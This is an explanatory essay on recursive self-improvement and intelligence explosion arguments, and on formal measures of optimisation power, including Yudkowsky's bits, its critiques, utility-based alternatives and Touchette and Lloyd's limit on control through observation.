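# Does the environment limit how intelligent an agent can become? Optimisation power and the dispute over recursive self-improvement

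## The question and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements increase its ability to make further improvements. The usual example is an AI system that works on its own design or its successor's. If each round of work makes the next more productive, a machine of roughly human ability might become far more capable than any person, and might do so quickly. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued about this possibility since the 1960s. The limits may come from the machine's hardware and algorithms, but they may also come from the environment in which it acts. The machine may already be doing as well as its environment allows, it may have too little to learn from, or the results of its experiments may come back too slowly.

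### Good's argument and its missing premise

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in a passage that Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess on what principles.

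Good had sketched the idea three years earlier, in more engineering detail, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good considered that machines might hit a "ceiling" and remain merely very useful for tasks such as information retrieval, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. The volume's editor added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

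The first step of the argument is almost true by definition, since a machine that beats every human at designing machines can design one that no human could. The later steps also require each improvement to make the next one achievable, and Good's paragraph gives no reason to believe that.

Chalmers exposed the gap by restating the argument as an induction. People create the first machine more intelligent than any human, that machine creates one more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin, and each later machine does the same. This requires that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could create. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it the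 most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. If a gain of 10 per cent led to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, the compounded gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

Chalmers pointed out that the thesis does not have to hold indefinitely. A hundred steps would do, if that is enough to reach superintelligence. He also warned that the result depends on how intelligence is measured. The argument can fail for the same machines on a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the measure has to stay close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

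### Agents, environments, policies and goals

An upper limit or diminishing returns could come from the machine's design or from its environment, and distinguishing these causes requires some defined terms. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They made this definition precise using the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

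A program that plays tic-tac-toe is an example of an agent. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, which in this case is the board, the rules and the opponent. On each turn the program observes the board and acts by placing a mark. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number, such as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

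The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In symbols, π(a | h) is the probability that the program takes action a after the history h, where h lists every observation, reward and action so far. If the program always takes the same action after the same history, that action has a probability of 1.

Improvement, in these terms, means switching to a policy with a higher expected reward, and the room for it depends on the environment as well as on the program. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time, and greater intelligence cannot improve on that. With heavily biased coins, it may be better to guess zero or two, but a player who does not know the bias has to watch some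 tosses first.

### Three ways the environment could set a limit

The ceiling claim is that an environment has a best possible policy, and an agent that has reached it gains nothing from more intelligence. The information claim is that the information an agent takes in limits how capable it can become. The rate claim is that self-improvement can go no faster than the environment yields experimental results and resources. Each claim can be true of one environment and false of another, and the example of a game-playing program is enough to show that they are distinct.

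An environment can cap an agent's intelligence without limiting its information or making it wait. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. Nothing there can behave more intelligently than an optimal strategy, so no intelligence explosion can happen, however fast the computers become. But a program that knows the rules can learn an optimal strategy by playing against itself, without seeing anybody else's games. It doesn't have to wait for an opponent either, since it plays both sides at the speed of its own processor.

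Suppose the program enters a recital contest. The organisers have produced an endless string of digits by rolling a ten-sided die, and they pay contestants more for each further digit recited correctly. This game has no best policy, because whatever a contestant recites, another who knows one more digit earns more. But if the organisers have published only the first thousand digits, no contestant, however intelligent, can get past the thousandth except by luck. In this contest, then, the ceiling claim is false and the information claim is true. If the contest uses the digits of π instead, the information claim is false too, because a short program can compute as many digits as time and memory permit.

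To illustrate the rate claim, suppose the program has a single human opponent, who plays chess by post at one move a week and whose weaknesses can't be worked out from the rules. Over enough years the program will see all it needs to, but it can't learn faster than the moves arrive. A processor a thousand times faster would only spend longer waiting for each letter. Hutter makes the general point that speeding up an agent alone is equivalent to slowing down its environment, so the agent can think longer about each observation but gets fewer of them for the time it spends. Suppose instead that the program receives an archive of a hundred of the opponent's old games on the first day and nothing afterwards. It can go through the archive as fast as it can compute, but after that it has no way to find out anything more about the player.

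All three claims have counterparts in the current debate about AI. Hutter raised the ceiling claim when he asked whether humans might already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals, which he doubted but could not rule out. Salvaggio (2026) makes a version of the information claim in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, comparing a fully enclosed self-improving system to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build into noise. The rate claim usually takes the form of a worry about scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data from four leading AI companies, and their two models produced conflicting results. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, list data, computing power and experiments among the bottlenecks that could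 make an acceleration fizzle out, though they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### What "complexity" can mean

How much an agent can gain from an environment seems to depend on how complex the environment is. Complexity has several loose meanings and one exact one, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

`xyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxyxy`

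`k7w2nq7vt9bh4xzwmc8e25rj3uatd6lk`

A very short program can produce the upper string by printing "xy" sixteen times. The lower string has no evident pattern, so a program that prints it more or less has to contain the whole string. The exact program lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings.

The digits of π look as patternless as rolls of a die, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low, which is why the two recital contests have such different results. No general method can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Compressing a file gives only an upper bound, because a shorter program that nobody has found may still exist.

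Used loosely, "complex" can mean that an environment is varied, difficult or simply big. A warehouse with a million identical switches is big, but one sentence can describe it. A program that has to play a hundred different easy board games faces variety without much difficulty. Chess has low Kolmogorov complexity, because its rules fit on a page, as would a program that plays it perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. It is still difficult because, as Hutter notes, that search is computationally infeasible. Pure noise has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but an agent can learn nothing from it. This is partly why Legg and Hutter considered only environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Without that restriction, most environments would be infinitely complex and would offer little structure to learn from.

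### Two disputed terms

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions of this and related terms from Good onwards, and most of the terms never spread beyond the publication that coined them. In the loosest use, any feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models counts. METR's researchers name Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects to such a definition because almost every technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* requires full autonomy, where AI systems build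 their own successors. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, has since called that the "maximalist" version and has also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound.

Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the term has drifted from its 2008 meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it, used it to mean one AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Current systems have no special insight into their own workings, and automated research may consist largely of curating data and tuning parameters, much like human research. Lermen thinks the difference matters because an AI rewriting its own algorithm would very likely lead to a fast takeoff, while the consequences of automated research are harder to predict. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, instead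 distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator such as a test suite, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria for improvement. Nearly all the papers surveyed concern the bounded kind.

Two papers from September 2026 avoid this dispute by defining a threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets it at self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* places it where a gain in AI research ability produces enough further research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. That point need not match any particular level of intelligence. The system the paper describes may include human researchers, laboratories and evaluation procedures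 as well as the model. What the system includes affects the information claim, because a test result from the laboratory is outside information for the model but not for a system that includes the laboratory.

"Optimisation power" is even more confusing, because it has two established senses and both appear in arguments about takeoff. In the essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky used it for how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would be if nothing were optimising, measured in bits. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that he divided this effort by the system's resistance to improvement to get its rate of progress. "Design effort" is a safer name for Bostrom's quantity. The two quantities can vary separately,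 since a chess program can keep winning games that random moves would almost never win while nobody works on improving it, and a laboratory can put a lot of work into a system that hardly gets better.

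## Measuring optimisation power by how improbable the outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure applies to anything that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others, such as a chess program, an engineer or natural selection. He published it in *Optimization* in September 2008 and explained it at greater length six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His first example was a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its atoms would be a vehicle, and most of those that would be vehicles would work less well than the Corolla. Its designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure how small the target was.

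### The definition and a worked example

To calculate the score, first rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the optimiser. Then choose a reference measure, which gives each outcome the probability it would have if nothing were optimising. If there are finitely many outcomes, it may be enough to treat them all as equally likely. Next, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened. The optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-two logarithm of that total:

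OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcomes at least as good as x)

Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because most optimisers achieve things far less probable than that. For example, shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Take a panel of twenty switches, and an agent that wants the longest possible unbroken run of "on" switches, counting from the left. The panel has 2²⁰ settings, or 1,048,576, and they are all equally likely if nobody touches it. Suppose the agent leaves the first ten switches on and the eleventh off. The settings at least as good as this one are those with the first ten switches on, whatever the position of the other ten. There are 2¹⁰ of them, or 1,024, so the score is

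−log₂(1,024 / 1,048,576) = −log₂(2⁻¹⁰) = 10 bits.

Scores for independent tasks add up. An agent that scores 10 bits on each of two such panels has achieved an outcome with a probability of one in 1,024 × 1,024, or 20 bits.

On a single panel, the maximum score is 20 bits, because the best outcome is the one setting with all the switches on, and its share of the total is 2⁻²⁰. A child who understands the goal can score as high as a machine far more intelligent than any human. In general, the highest possible score is minus the logarithm of the reference probability of the best outcomes, so a small outcome space caps the score however intelligent the agent is. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the extreme case of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then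 uses a star's energy to make sure the coin is gone.

An open-ended game may have no such cap. In the recital contest with random digits, a guesser has a 10⁻ⁿ chance of getting the first n digits right. A contestant who recites all thousand published digits therefore scores about 3,322 bits, and each further digit would add another 3.3. The score stops rising there because the contestant has no information about later digits, even though higher-scoring outcomes remain possible.

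The score depends just as much on the reference measure. Suppose the factory ships half of its panels with the first ten switches on, and the rest with at least one of those ten off. The agent gets its panel to the same final setting as before, but the 1,024 settings that are at least as good now have a combined probability of one half, so the same result scores 1 bit instead of 10. If the last ten switches are still random, the maximum score falls from 20 bits to 11.

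People make a similar adjustment when they judge how impressive a solution is. Yudkowsky noted that they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. In effect, their reference measure already includes much of human intelligence. He thought this was one reason many people said AI had made no progress. They were comparing machines with what a person finds without effort rather than with random noise, which would have been a fairer baseline.

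### The world without the optimiser

The factory's records would settle the reference measure for the panels, but most real cases have no such records. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong complained in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that nobody had defined what counts as a random try. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, from November 2012, lists several possible meanings of "in the absence of" an optimiser. The matter that makes up the optimiser might be gone, it might be present but inactive, or the optimiser might never have existed. Such an absence is easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

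One commenter on that essay proposed replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. If an AI can affect the world only through a network cable, we can treat every signal it could send as equally likely and work out the result of each. This separates the quality of an agent's decisions from its physical strength. A paralysed person doesn't score lower for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would have raised it.

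The reply was that natural selection and forest fires have no clear output channel, and that random output is often destructive. A car steered at random swerves and hits things, while a car with no driver stays where it is. An agent that keeps the car parked would therefore score well against a baseline of random steering, because it avoids a lot of likely damage, but would score zero against a baseline of an empty car.

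Armstrong also pointed out that a complete description of the world includes whether the optimiser is in it, so no outcome with the optimiser present is identical to one without it. Comparing them requires ignoring some details, and the definition does not specify which.

### Recognising an optimiser whose goals are unknown

Yudkowsky also wanted to use the measure to detect optimisers. He argued that an outcome that would be very improbable without optimisation is strong evidence that an optimiser was involved. But the calculation needs a preference ordering, and anyone free to choose the ordering can give any outcome the maximum score. If we assume the agent at the panel wanted every switch exactly where it ended up, its score is 20 bits instead of 10.

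To prevent this, Yudkowsky required that the supposed goal improve predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity of assuming an optimiser with that goal. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the optimiser's power, and then predicts what will happen next. He also put this in terms of message length. A description of events that states the goal and the power should be shorter overall than one that doesn't. Specifying one arbitrary setting of the panel takes 20 bits, which cancels the 20 bits gained by calling that setting the goal. "As many switches as possible from the left" is a short description, and it will be useful again if the agent moves on to another panel.

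The same test rules out explaining a random-looking string of thirty coin tosses as the work of a mind that wanted exactly that string. It also rules out attributing a desire to a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" is a simpler description. Attributing a goal is useful when the end is easier to predict than the steps. An opponent of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could predict its victory much more easily than its moves.

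The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that unless the range of plausible preferences was narrow enough, any behaviour could count as optimising something, though he added that this didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered that most optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone observes them, and that similar things often have similar preferences. He also thought people could sometimes recognise an optimiser's work without knowing its final goal. For example, explorers who found alien cables made of an excellent superconductor could tell that something had solved the problem of moving electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for.

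Another commenter objected to the score's use of a tail probability, the chance of getting this outcome or a better one if nothing is optimising. The strength of the evidence for an optimiser depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of exactly this outcome with an optimiser and without one. Suppose everyone knows that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter allowed that the tail probability might work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but Yudkowsky had not stated that assumption. The score can still measure how improbable an outcome is, but the objection means that a high score is not sufficient evidence of an optimiser by itself.

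Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a later measure, based on how well an agent's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a given goal, but part of their argument also applies to Yudkowsky's bits. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals can fit the same run through a maze but rank other outcomes differently, so they can give different scores. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Yudkowsky had accepted some of this in 2008. He called his criteria epistemic, and said that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving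 parts of a machine.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze with no cheese, where random wandering is indistinguishable from the best possible search. All outcomes in this maze are equally good, so every mouse scores zero on Yudkowsky's measure. A score of zero can therefore be due to the environment as well as the agent. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a random baseline, but compares the agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

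### Why bits are not intelligence

Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Another commenter imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then bring about far less probable outcomes than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Armstrong made a similar comparison between an idiot king and a brilliant peasant. He didn't consider this a flaw in the measure, since he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances.

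Yudkowsky agreed that bits alone don't amount to intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The "cross-domain" part excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human can learn to do either by watching. Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess but could do nothing else. The "efficient" part takes account of the resources used. Natural selection produced the butterfly, which human engineers could not build, but Yudkowsky still called evolution stupid by human standards because it uses so much more time and material than engineers do. For the same reason, he rejected a suggestion that an AI's intelligence could be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Those are resources, and a more intelligent system should need less of them for the same result.

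Efficiency has to be measured separately because the bits leave out the number of trials, the time and the computing power used. Tim Tyler, who commented on several of these essays, pointed out that without such a count the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. On the panel, this search would take 1,048,576 tries and score the full 20 bits.

In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it. If somebody is going to smash the machine in a year and the search would take longer than that, the machine scores nothing because it achieves nothing. This is a fair answer to the charge that the measure ignores time, but it means that an algorithm has no score of its own, since exhaustive search gets one score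 with ten minutes to run and another with ten years.

Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson said this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky admitted that it was "handwaving". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the minds may not be equally well designed. In fact, the second is much better designed. Random guessing takes about 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) tries to hit a 40-bit target, so at one operation per guess it would do roughly as well as the first mind. Hitting an 80-bit target would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses, some 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind needed.

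Hanson preferred a production function, an economist's formula for how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky objected that this requires someone to value the inputs and outputs. Market prices can supply those values for a firm, but someone measuring the intelligence of the whole economy can't take prices for granted. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He still ranked humans above evolution on that test, because he expected that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology.

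### Rare outcomes that are easy to reach

A bigger outcome space can raise the score without making the task harder, so scores from different outcome spaces are a poor guide to which agent did the harder task. Armstrong, who credited the point to Tyler, described an agent that has to print a non-negative integer and prefers smaller numbers. The agent prints 0, which scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 bits if it can handle twenty, although the answer is equally obvious in both cases.

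A reader named Toby sharpened the problem with two tasks, each requiring a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only all zeros or all ones will do. In the second, the string must be a music file that sounds like a nice song. Printing ten million zeros scores 9,999,999 bits. Composing the song is harder but scores fewer bits, because there are many more nice songs than uniform strings.

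Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string seems easy only because a person sees at once that a short program would print it. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester would find the uniform string harder to hit than the song. He concluded that human impressiveness is a complicated notion that should be built from the simpler notion of optimisation. According to a further comment, this holds only if the tester just accepts or rejects each string. If it also reports how close each attempt came, the uniform string is again much easier to hit.

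Shane Legg raised a general form of this objection, that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no helpful structure. Another commenter suggested converting the hard space into an easy one before comparing the targets. Legg answered that one can always do this by listing the options from best to worst, but that making the list requires having already solved the problem.

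In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky accepted that some spaces are easier to search than others. But he didn't think there was any absolute measure of this ease, apart from random selection, because it depends on who is searching. For example, natural selection moves along a smooth slope in small steps, while a human would work out the slope's shape and jump ahead.

He used checkers to show the problem with counting ease against an optimiser. Researchers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. If having a reliable recipe meant that no optimisation was going on, playing checkers would take no more optimisation power than water needs to run downhill. Tyler objected that a problem with a known solution may still have taken optimisation to solve. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't count predictability against the program, because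 it compares the program's results with those of random play and ignores how the program chooses its moves.

A system's score also depends on how many occasions are counted. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the program once, but the program has to find good moves in every game. Since scores for independent tasks add up, its total rises with every win even though it plays no better. One commenter therefore proposed separating the bits a system scores on one occasion from its average over many, which would also reduce the effect of luck.

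### How much better the outcome is

Armstrong also objected in *How to measure optimisation power* that bits reflect how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He saw little to fear in an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

Some people who replied thought this counted in the measure's favour. They argued that if so much extra search gains so little, the world doesn't allow much optimisation in that direction. One gave the example of a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add no more than 0.01. The agent's score can keep rising long after the benefit has almost stopped growing, because the problem, rather than the agent, limits the gain.

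That defence explains why more bits need not mean more benefit, but a score based on rank alone is still a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes, numbered from 0 to 7, with higher numbers better. Reaching outcome 7 scores 3 bits, outcome 6 scores 2 and outcome 4 scores 1. Suppose a system has an even chance of reaching outcome 7 or outcome 4. Its average score is 2 bits, the same as for reaching outcome 6 with certainty. But if outcome 7 is worth ten trillion and the others are worth no more than 6, the gamble is far better than outcome 6. If outcome 6 is also worth almost ten trillion, the gamble is far worse. The scores are the same in both cases because the ranking is the same.

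Yudkowsky said in 2008 that judging decisions under uncertainty requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value and not just a rank. An observer can then calculate what share of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's, but must supply the probabilities of each plan's outcomes. If the agent's own probabilities are better than the observer's, the observer will underestimate its power. Yudkowsky thought the main sign of this would be that the agent's plans consistently turn out better than the observer expected.

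## Other measures, and how much control an observation can buy

Yudkowsky's way of handling uncertain outcomes requires a count of all the plans an agent could have chosen. Building utilities into the score for outcomes would be simpler, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviewed several ways to do so in May 2023. The hope was to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon had done for information, which was a vague idea until he showed how to measure it in bits. Three months later, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, listed the properties such a measure should have and proved that little besides expected utility satisfies the formal ones.

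### Where ranking and utility disagree

One of their proofs uses three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, each with a probability of one third under the reference measure. A cautious policy always gets the middle outcome. A gambling policy has an even chance of getting the best or the worst outcome. The cautious policy has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, and it gives the gamble a higher score than the cautious policy. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so the cautious policy scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits.

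*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried weighting the outcomes by utility. It measured every utility from the worst outcome upwards, and asked what share of the expected utility under the reference measure comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In this example, the middle and best outcomes supply all of it, so the cautious policy scores 0 bits. The best outcome alone supplies four sevenths, so the gamble averages 0.40 bits and still scores higher.

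Adding a terrible outcome that can never happen also changes this score. By the formula in both posts, it raises the score towards Yudkowsky's, although the posts say it could make the score arbitrarily low. For example, an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the cautious policy's score from 0 to 0.58 bits. The objection still holds, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

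Other proposals face the problem that utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every utility, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change an agent's choices between gambles. John Wentworth turned utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average length of a message that reports the outcome, in a code designed for those probabilities. The cautious policy beats the gamble by one bit on this measure, but that is just the difference in expected utility. If we multiply all the utilities by ten, the lead becomes ten bits.

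A version of Alex Altair's 2012 proposal divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the expected utility under the reference measure. The cautious policy scores 0.29, but adding ten to every utility cuts that to 0.05.

### What a measure cannot have all at once

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure with six formal properties:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
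- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- A policy scores zero if its expected utility is the same as under the reference measure.
- A policy with a higher expected utility always has a higher score.
- If an agent picks one of two policies at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of picking each.

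They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird". It should offer insights that are hard to get directly from the utility function, and it shouldn't depend on impossible outcomes.

Some measures have all six formal properties, but they are all expected utility in different units. The averaging property means that a policy's score is the average of the scores for single outcomes. Since higher expected utility always means a higher score, those outcome scores must rank every possible gamble exactly as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two functions rank all gambles the same way only if one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. The zero property then fixes the shift. In the example, subtracting 7/3 from each utility and dividing by 4 gives the cautious policy 1/6 and the gamble −1/12. A clever choice of scale might still produce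 something interesting, so the two authors called their result moderately strong evidence that the whole list is unattainable.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging property. His measure looks for the smallest change to the reference measure that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the policy's. If the policy changed the world more than that, the rest was wasted motion. The size of the change from a distribution p to a distribution p′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

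D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / p′(x)]

In the example, the smallest change that reaches an expected utility of 3 gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The divergence, 0.14 bits, is the cautious policy's score. The gamble does worse than the reference measure, so its score is minus the size of the smallest change that would raise it to the reference level.

| Measure | Cautious policy | Gamble |
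|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Utility-weighted bits, averaged | 0 | 0.40 |
| Altair's relative gain | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Garrabrant's smallest change | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure has the other five formal properties and ranks policies in the same order as expected utility. The tradeoff is that a policy's score is no longer an average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

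Some readers doubted that a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. One commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, a measure based on expected utility must score it higher, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation should count. Altair has argued for keeping to a ranking, because natural selection can move a system up an ordering without weighing one gamble against another. But according to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a ranking gives no way to average an agent's results over time, so one has to pick a single result, such as the worst or the median.

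### Systems that return to a target

All the bit measures need a reference measure with the optimiser left out, so whoever applies them has to know where the optimiser is. Abram Demski made this point in *Meaning & Agency* (2023) with Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but is confident of arriving. To construct a reference measure in which the friend turns at random, the visitor has to single out the friend and set aside only the belief that the friend is heading for the airport. Demski concluded that this procedure is better for checking on agents one has already located than for finding them.

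Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without such a baseline. The system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The definition covers the whole system, so it doesn't require identifying which part is the optimiser.

The two approaches can give different answers even for simple objects. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side, and rolls back after a nudge, fits Flint's definition. It scores zero bits if the reference measure includes gravity, since it would have ended up there anyway. Conversely, if somebody sets all twenty switches on the panel from the earlier example to "on" and leaves, that outcome scores 20 bits, but the panel by itself isn't an optimising system because nothing in it will correct a switch that someone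 later flips.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. Selection means examining many candidates and keeping the best, as a search program does. Control means steering the one situation that exists, as a thermostat or a guided missile does, with no chance to try an action and take it back. A chess program does both, since it selects among imagined lines of play and then makes a move it can't undo. Counting outcomes is natural for selection because the candidates are available to count. For a controller, all but one of the outcomes are hypothetical, and its success depends heavily on what it can observe before it acts.

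### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

In engineering terms, a controller that acts without observing the system is open-loop, and one that uses observations is closed-loop. "Blind" and "sighted" are plainer names. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that observation can improve control only up to a limit. They gave a fuller statement and a new proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Like Flint, they were interested in systems that end up in few states after starting from many, and they measured the narrowing by the fall in entropy. Entropy is the uncertainty about which state a system is in, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so a system with 2ⁿ equally likely states has an entropy of n bits. The theorem is

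ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open,max + I(X;C)

where

- X is the state of the system before the agent acts, and C is the action it chooses.
- ΔH_closed is the fall in entropy that the sighted agent achieves, from the state before the action to the state after it.
- ΔH_open,max is the largest fall in entropy that any blind agent could achieve with the same set of actions, starting from any probability distribution over states.
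- I(X;C) is the mutual information between state and action, which is how many bits of uncertainty about X would disappear if we learned C. It is zero for a blind agent.

Their standard example amounts to a single switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The agent can leave it alone or flip it. Flipping a random switch leaves it random, so a blind agent can't reduce the entropy. An agent that sees the switch gains one bit of information and can always turn it off, which removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the information gained and the entropy removed both fall to 0.53 bits. But if the agent also had a button that turned the switch off whatever its position, it could remove the full bit without seeing the switch.

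The proof treats a sighted agent as a collection of blind ones, one for each action. When the sighted agent chooses a particular action, it does what a blind agent would do if it always took that action and faced a narrower range of starting states. It therefore can't reduce the entropy of that narrower range by more than ΔH_open,max. The observation has already narrowed the range by I(X;C) bits on average, and adding the two gives the bound. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to other convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

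*Proof Explained*, a commentary on the theorem, shows why the phrase "starting from any probability distribution" is needed by describing an environment with a hidden string of five binary digits. If the agent submits the same string, the result is 00000. If it submits anything else, the result is one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the hidden string is equally likely to be either of two known strings, so that the entropy is 1 bit. A sighted agent always matches the string, which reduces the entropy to zero. A blind agent can guess right at most half the time, and even then the entropy rises to about 3.48 bits.

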